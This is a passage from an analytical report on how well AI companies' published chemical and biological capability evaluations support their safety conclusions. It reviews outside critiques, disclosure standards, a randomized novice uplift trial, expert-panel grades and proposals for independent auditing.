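This is a better explanation than anything Anthropic gave for Sonnet 4. It identifies what the model can't do and explains how that relates to what the threshold requires, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. But Anthropic still hasn't said what result would change its mind. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these reports in detail, agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", which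 usually works but may not catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

The version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on tests that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons, so verdicts from different months may not refer to exactly the same threshold. An overall assessment suits evidence this messy, but it also makes a conclusion harder for outsiders to prove wrong, which was much of Stein-Perlman's complaint.

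OpenAI's recent practice looks similar in outline. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, published in October 2026, covers a model for life sciences research. The biology tests still include the open-answer version of ProtocolQA and the virology troubleshooting questions that OpenAI used on o3, plus newer tests of laboratory troubleshooting and of predicting how proteins behave. The addendum also covers biological safeguards and "trust-based access", under which what users can do with the model depends on how much OpenAI trusts them.

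Much now depends on safeguards, but a capability report shows only how they performed at launch, and they can change afterward. SecureBio regularly runs a set of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, on models from ten developers. In its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most models' scores stayed flat between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. That change made the model more useful, but its refusals of hazardous prompts could change just as quietly.

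### Did the models of 2025 help novices in the laboratory?

The best evidence on whether the companies were right in 2025 is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory trial that finished after the disputed reports came out. Luca Righetti, who had criticised OpenAI's tests of o1-preview, co-authored the paper. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Participants attempted five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many completed the core set. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

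This is probably the larger study that Anthropic said in September 2025 it was co-sponsoring through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit. If so, AI companies helped pay for a result that favours them, although advance registration limits how much sponsors' interests can shape the analysis.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
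| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The completion rates amount to about four people with AI and five without, a difference well within chance (P = 0.76). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest lead, in cell culture, just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also probably got further through the intermediate steps of each task.

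This counts against the idea that mid-2025 models turned ordinary novices into competent virologists. It also shows that exam scores can be very misleading, since the models of that period outscored expert virologists on troubleshooting questions, yet nearly everyone who had their help failed to complete the core tasks. In a separate study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology questions as novices without it, but much of that advantage seems to disappear in the lab. The low completion rates also undercut the hint from Anthropic's pilot that hands-on skill might not be much of an obstacle.

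But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that AI had no effect. So few people finished that a rough calculation from the completion counts allows for anything from AI cutting the success rate by nearly four-fifths to almost tripling it. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the trial would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as it had. The pooled estimate is more precise because it uses all the tasks, but its interval also includes a doubling. Whether a doubling would matter depends on how much uplift a company considers acceptable. Anthropic had accepted an uplift of up to 2.8× in its planning trial, and the whole interval falls below that, although the planning trial scored written plans rather than success in a laboratory.

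The trial also measured the average novice, whereas a real attacker might be more determined, have more time or work with others. And it didn't cover the earlier stages of an attack, such as planning and getting materials, where Anthropic's trial had found clear gains.

So the companies were probably right that their spring 2025 models would not have given a typical novice large, reliable help with laboratory work. Whether the models could have made a rare, capable attacker significantly more dangerous is still unknown. OpenAI cleared o3 in April and Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 in May, before the trial had begun, and the evidence they published at the time was weak regardless of the trial's result.

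The trial also provides little evidence about current models. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The companies had denied in spring 2025 that their models could do this.

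## Do outside reviewers agree?

Outside reviewers mostly agree with Stein-Perlman that capability reports explain too little. They agree less about how good the companies' testing was, and several think the companies were probably right anyway.

### What the reports leave out

The most systematic check is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti published in October 2025. They compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a disclosure standard that all three researchers had helped write. STREAM is a checklist of what reports on chemical and biological tests should disclose, such as how many questions a test has, who marked the answers, which version of the model was tested and how human experts did. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society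 and the AI companies while writing it.

For most tests, two of the three authors separately judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and wrote down their reasons. For Gemini, only one of them made these first judgments. All three then discussed the judgments and voted on the few they couldn't agree on. They sent the results to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finishing.

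Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more of the three reports, and eight of those were met fully. But that total combines the best parts of all three reports, and no single test came close to it. The best-reported Claude test met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and o3's ProtocolQA test met 11 of the 20 that applied. No Gemini test met more than 5 of 19.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They had no example questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete statement of what evidence would overturn the company's conclusion. Stein-Perlman had asked for that statement in June. Reed and colleagues are more sympathetic about its absence. They accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh all its evidence together instead of setting a pass mark. They suggest that it publish a rough set of results that would signal higher risk, which it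 could revise later.

A missing detail can matter a lot. Google DeepMind, for example, left out expert scores when it reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. When Reed and colleagues added them from other studies, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. They point out that the comparison on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is unfair, because the experts had to find every correct statement in a list, while Gemini had to pick a single right answer. Even without that test, Gemini's scores look much less reassuring next to the experts'.

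The other example is OpenAI's use of the same easier format, which made o3 look no better at virology than the older o1. Both scored 59%, but when SecureBio, which makes the test, gave them the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its advice to use the harder version after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it. Still, both models had scored well above the human average, so their tie revealed little about how close o3 was to the threshold.

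STREAM measures how well a company reports its tests, not whether the tests are good or the model is safe, so a company could meet every criterion with a careful description of a useless test. The standard also leaves out uplift trials and red-teaming, which seem to have separated Claude Opus 4 from Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison therefore supports Stein-Perlman's complaint about missing explanations, but it can't show whether Anthropic was right to clear Sonnet 4.

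### How much can the scores show?

Better reporting wouldn't help much if the tests themselves reveal little. On 13 June 2025, four days after Stein-Perlman's post, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research organisation Epoch AI examined this problem in a review of eight companies' biological tests. Like Righetti, they found low scores much more informative than high ones.

Part of the problem is the test questions. Ho and Berg thought that many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy set resembled a science quiz. The errors in ProtocolQA are artificial, and an attacker could look up the correct procedure. Ho and Berg considered VCT much more informative because it covers practical knowledge that is hard to find online.

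They also thought Anthropic was probably wrong to call VCT saturated, since the best score at the time was only about 44%. Both views have merit, because once models had outscored the experts, the test could no longer rule out a danger but could still show which model was better.

People who doubt that chatbots make biological attacks more likely usually argue that attackers would still need hands-on skill, which comes only from practice, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg found that the companies' tests barely address either obstacle. But they weren't convinced that these obstacles settle the matter, since virologists don't seem to treat hands-on skill as much more important than other barriers, and many people already have access to laboratories.

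They concluded that the danger was plausible and the tests couldn't rule it out, so Anthropic was "largely justified" in putting stronger safeguards on Opus 4. This fits with Stein-Perlman's critique, which is mostly about models that companies cleared. Ho and Berg didn't say whether OpenAI should have added safeguards to o3, although o3 had the highest VCT score they knew of. They pointed out that companies rarely run each other's private tests, so nobody could tell how OpenAI's models would have done in Anthropic's uplift trial.

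They were also puzzled by that trial's thresholds, and suggest that the "raw uplift" of 0.8 might mean the gain divided by the score of the group with AI. If so, it is the same as the 5× threshold, because going from 25% to 125% is a gain of 100 points, and 100/125 is 0.8. That would explain where the number came from, but no one could reach the threshold, because scores can't exceed 100%.

In mid-2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a chance of perhaps 35% that o3, with good elicitation, was above OpenAI's threshold for biological and similar weapons. Greenblatt thought Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 might plausibly be over their companies' thresholds too. All three models outscored expert virologists on VCT, and no public test ruled out the danger. Anthropic's uplift trial came closest to doing so, but Anthropic had published few details of it and hadn't run it on the other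 companies' models.

On this estimate, OpenAI was probably right about o3. But few readers would have been reassured if OpenAI had written that there was a one-in-three chance its model needed stronger safeguards. The estimate is also a rough guess, since Greenblatt was not an expert in some of the relevant fields and relied heavily on other people's knowledge. In the laboratory trial that finished later, AI gave novices no significant advantage on the core tasks, which is a reason to lower the estimate somewhat.

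Greenblatt thought Anthropic had handled these tests better than its competitors, but that the public evidence was consistent with Anthropic picking thresholds to get the result it wanted. Anthropic was cautious with Opus 4 even though the model's uplift score was acceptable, which is some evidence against this.

### Agreeing with the answer but not the argument

Greenblatt reviewed another Anthropic report in November 2025, on Claude Opus 4.5. This time Greenblatt agreed that the model was very likely below the thresholds in question, but would have been much less sure from the report alone. Greenblatt also relied on other evidence, including METR's measurements of the length of tasks models can complete, and on the assumption that Opus 4.5 was not a big jump from earlier models.

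The report's evidence was thin in several places. Models had already done so well on most of the AI research tests that Anthropic relied on a survey of its own staff. Anthropic would treat the model as below the threshold as long as most respondents thought it couldn't do a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. Greenblatt pointed out that even a quarter of the staff thinking it could do the job would be strong evidence that it might be over the threshold.

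For biology, Anthropic seemed to rely mainly on a written uplift trial to judge whether the model could help a moderately resourced state programme. The model came extremely close to the limit in that trial. Anthropic gave no threshold for cyberattacks.

Greenblatt partly blamed Anthropic and partly the difficulty of the problem. He suggested that a company could reasonably admit that good testing had become too hard and that it was making its best guess. That claim would be weaker than the ones companies usually make, but easier to defend.

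A year later Mowshowitz reached a similar verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2, but worried that Anthropic's tests might miss a sudden jump in ability. Greenblatt's review helps explain why this matters. Reviewers who trust a conclusion because the new model is probably a lot like the last one are most likely to be wrong when it is much better, which is when the tests matter most.

These reviewers also influenced one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. Righetti, who had criticised OpenAI's tests of o1-preview, helped write STREAM and the comparison based on it. Righetti and Greenblatt gave feedback on Epoch AI's review. So did Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who co-wrote STREAM and helped create VCT.

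### Grades from expert panels

The Future of Life Institute uses different reviewers, mostly university researchers and governance specialists. Its staff collect public documents and survey the companies, and a panel of six to eight experts then grades each company. The institute can't check most of what the companies tell it. Its *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) called for binding oversight and outside checks on risk assessments, which is unsurprising from an advocacy group. The institute also isn't wholly independent of Stein-Perlman, since the 2026 edition of the index names AI Lab Watch as an inspiration and uses its list of safety research.

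Risk assessment, one of the six areas the panels grade, includes capability tests, elicitation, uplift trials and outside testing. The summer 2025 grades come from a copy of the Future of Life Institute's full report. The later grades are in the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the institute's *AI Safety Index*.

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | C+ | C | C- |
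| Winter 2025 | B | B | C+ |
| Summer 2026 | C+ | C+ | C+ |

The rise and fall may not mean much, because each expert decides how much weight to give each part of the evidence, and two members left the panel and one joined between the last two editions. The experts' comments are more useful. In summer 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, one expert complained that the reasoning linking a test to the risk "is usually absent" and had "very low confidence that dangerous capabilities are being detected in time". This is very close to Stein-Perlman's main complaint, and the panel was grading the same generation of reports.

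The companies differed widely in how much they had published. The Future of Life Institute counted 36 pages on severe risks in Anthropic's Claude 4 report, 16 in OpenAI's on o3, eight in Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in Meta's on Llama 4. It found nothing relevant from xAI for Grok 3. Stein-Perlman criticised the companies that published the most, so readers can't tell from the critique which companies were least careful.

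The winter grades of B look generous, because in the same edition the Future of Life Institute described the tests' validity as weak and outside reviews as "far from independent". The panel also praised all three leading companies for strong elicitation, though Stein-Perlman had called their elicitation poor. The companies may have improved in the meantime, or the panel and Stein-Perlman may have been judging different things. At least in the 2026 edition, the institute rates how clearly a company explains its elicitation, which a company can do well even if its method is poor.

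By summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, though all three companies had the same letter grade. It cited OpenAI's wider range of tests and varied outside testers. A year earlier, AI Lab Watch had ranked OpenAI third overall, behind Google DeepMind, but it scored a different mix of practices.

OpenAI's lead doesn't resolve Stein-Perlman's main complaint either, because a company can test for more dangers and invite more people to help without explaining why the results mean its model is safe. The panel found that companies rarely gave numerical thresholds. It also noted that no company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model under review, although Anthropic had run two on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

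### Who checks the companies' tests?

Several of these reviewers recommend letting someone independent see what the company won't publish. McCaslin and colleagues propose a version called attestation, in which a company gives the sensitive details to an outside body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that body's statement in its report. The outside body might confirm, for example, that the elicitation followed good practice.

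Greenblatt went further, wanting auditors with no conflict of interest to examine the company's decision and publicly give their own view of it, including how uncertain they were. This would answer Stein-Perlman better, because someone can confirm that a company ran a test properly without judging whether the company's conclusion follows from the results. One person who replied to Greenblatt worried that publicly admitting that a model could help make weapons might encourage people to try, and suggested letting the outside body decide what to publish.

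Neither version was common practice by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest index. The institute looked for companies that had paid independent experts to check the companies' dangerous-capability evaluations and interpretation of the results. It found no mention of this for any of the nine companies' flagship models.

Outside testing was much more common than outside review, but an outside tester runs its own tests on the model and may never see the company's tests or its reasons for clearing the model. Outside testing is still valuable because it can find abilities that the company missed.

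Outside testers' freedom varied a lot. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave outside groups up to three weeks with the model, including versions that refused fewer requests. SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model's biological abilities. But testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish their findings before the model's release, and OpenAI had the final say over what went into its own report. By the time the outside tests finished, OpenAI's staff had already been using the model widely.

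Google DeepMind published its own summary of what its testers found. It paid the testers but said the payments didn't depend on their conclusions. Anthropic let testers publish their findings after it had reviewed them. For Claude Opus 4.7, the institute listed only one outside organisation, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested for cyberattacks and misaligned behaviour but didn't test biology.

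Z.ai, a Chinese company, was the only one in the winter edition that let outside testers publish without censorship. In the summer 2026 survey, it said it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

The law may change some of this. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits companies that sign it to using independent testers, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable tester. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company and must get unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes under the law. The company must then publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days.

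This is much closer to what the reviewers asked for, but the auditor checks whether the company met its legal obligations, including those about its own safety framework. If the framework is vague about what test results would count as dangerous, the company could pass the audit without explaining why its results show that a model is safe.
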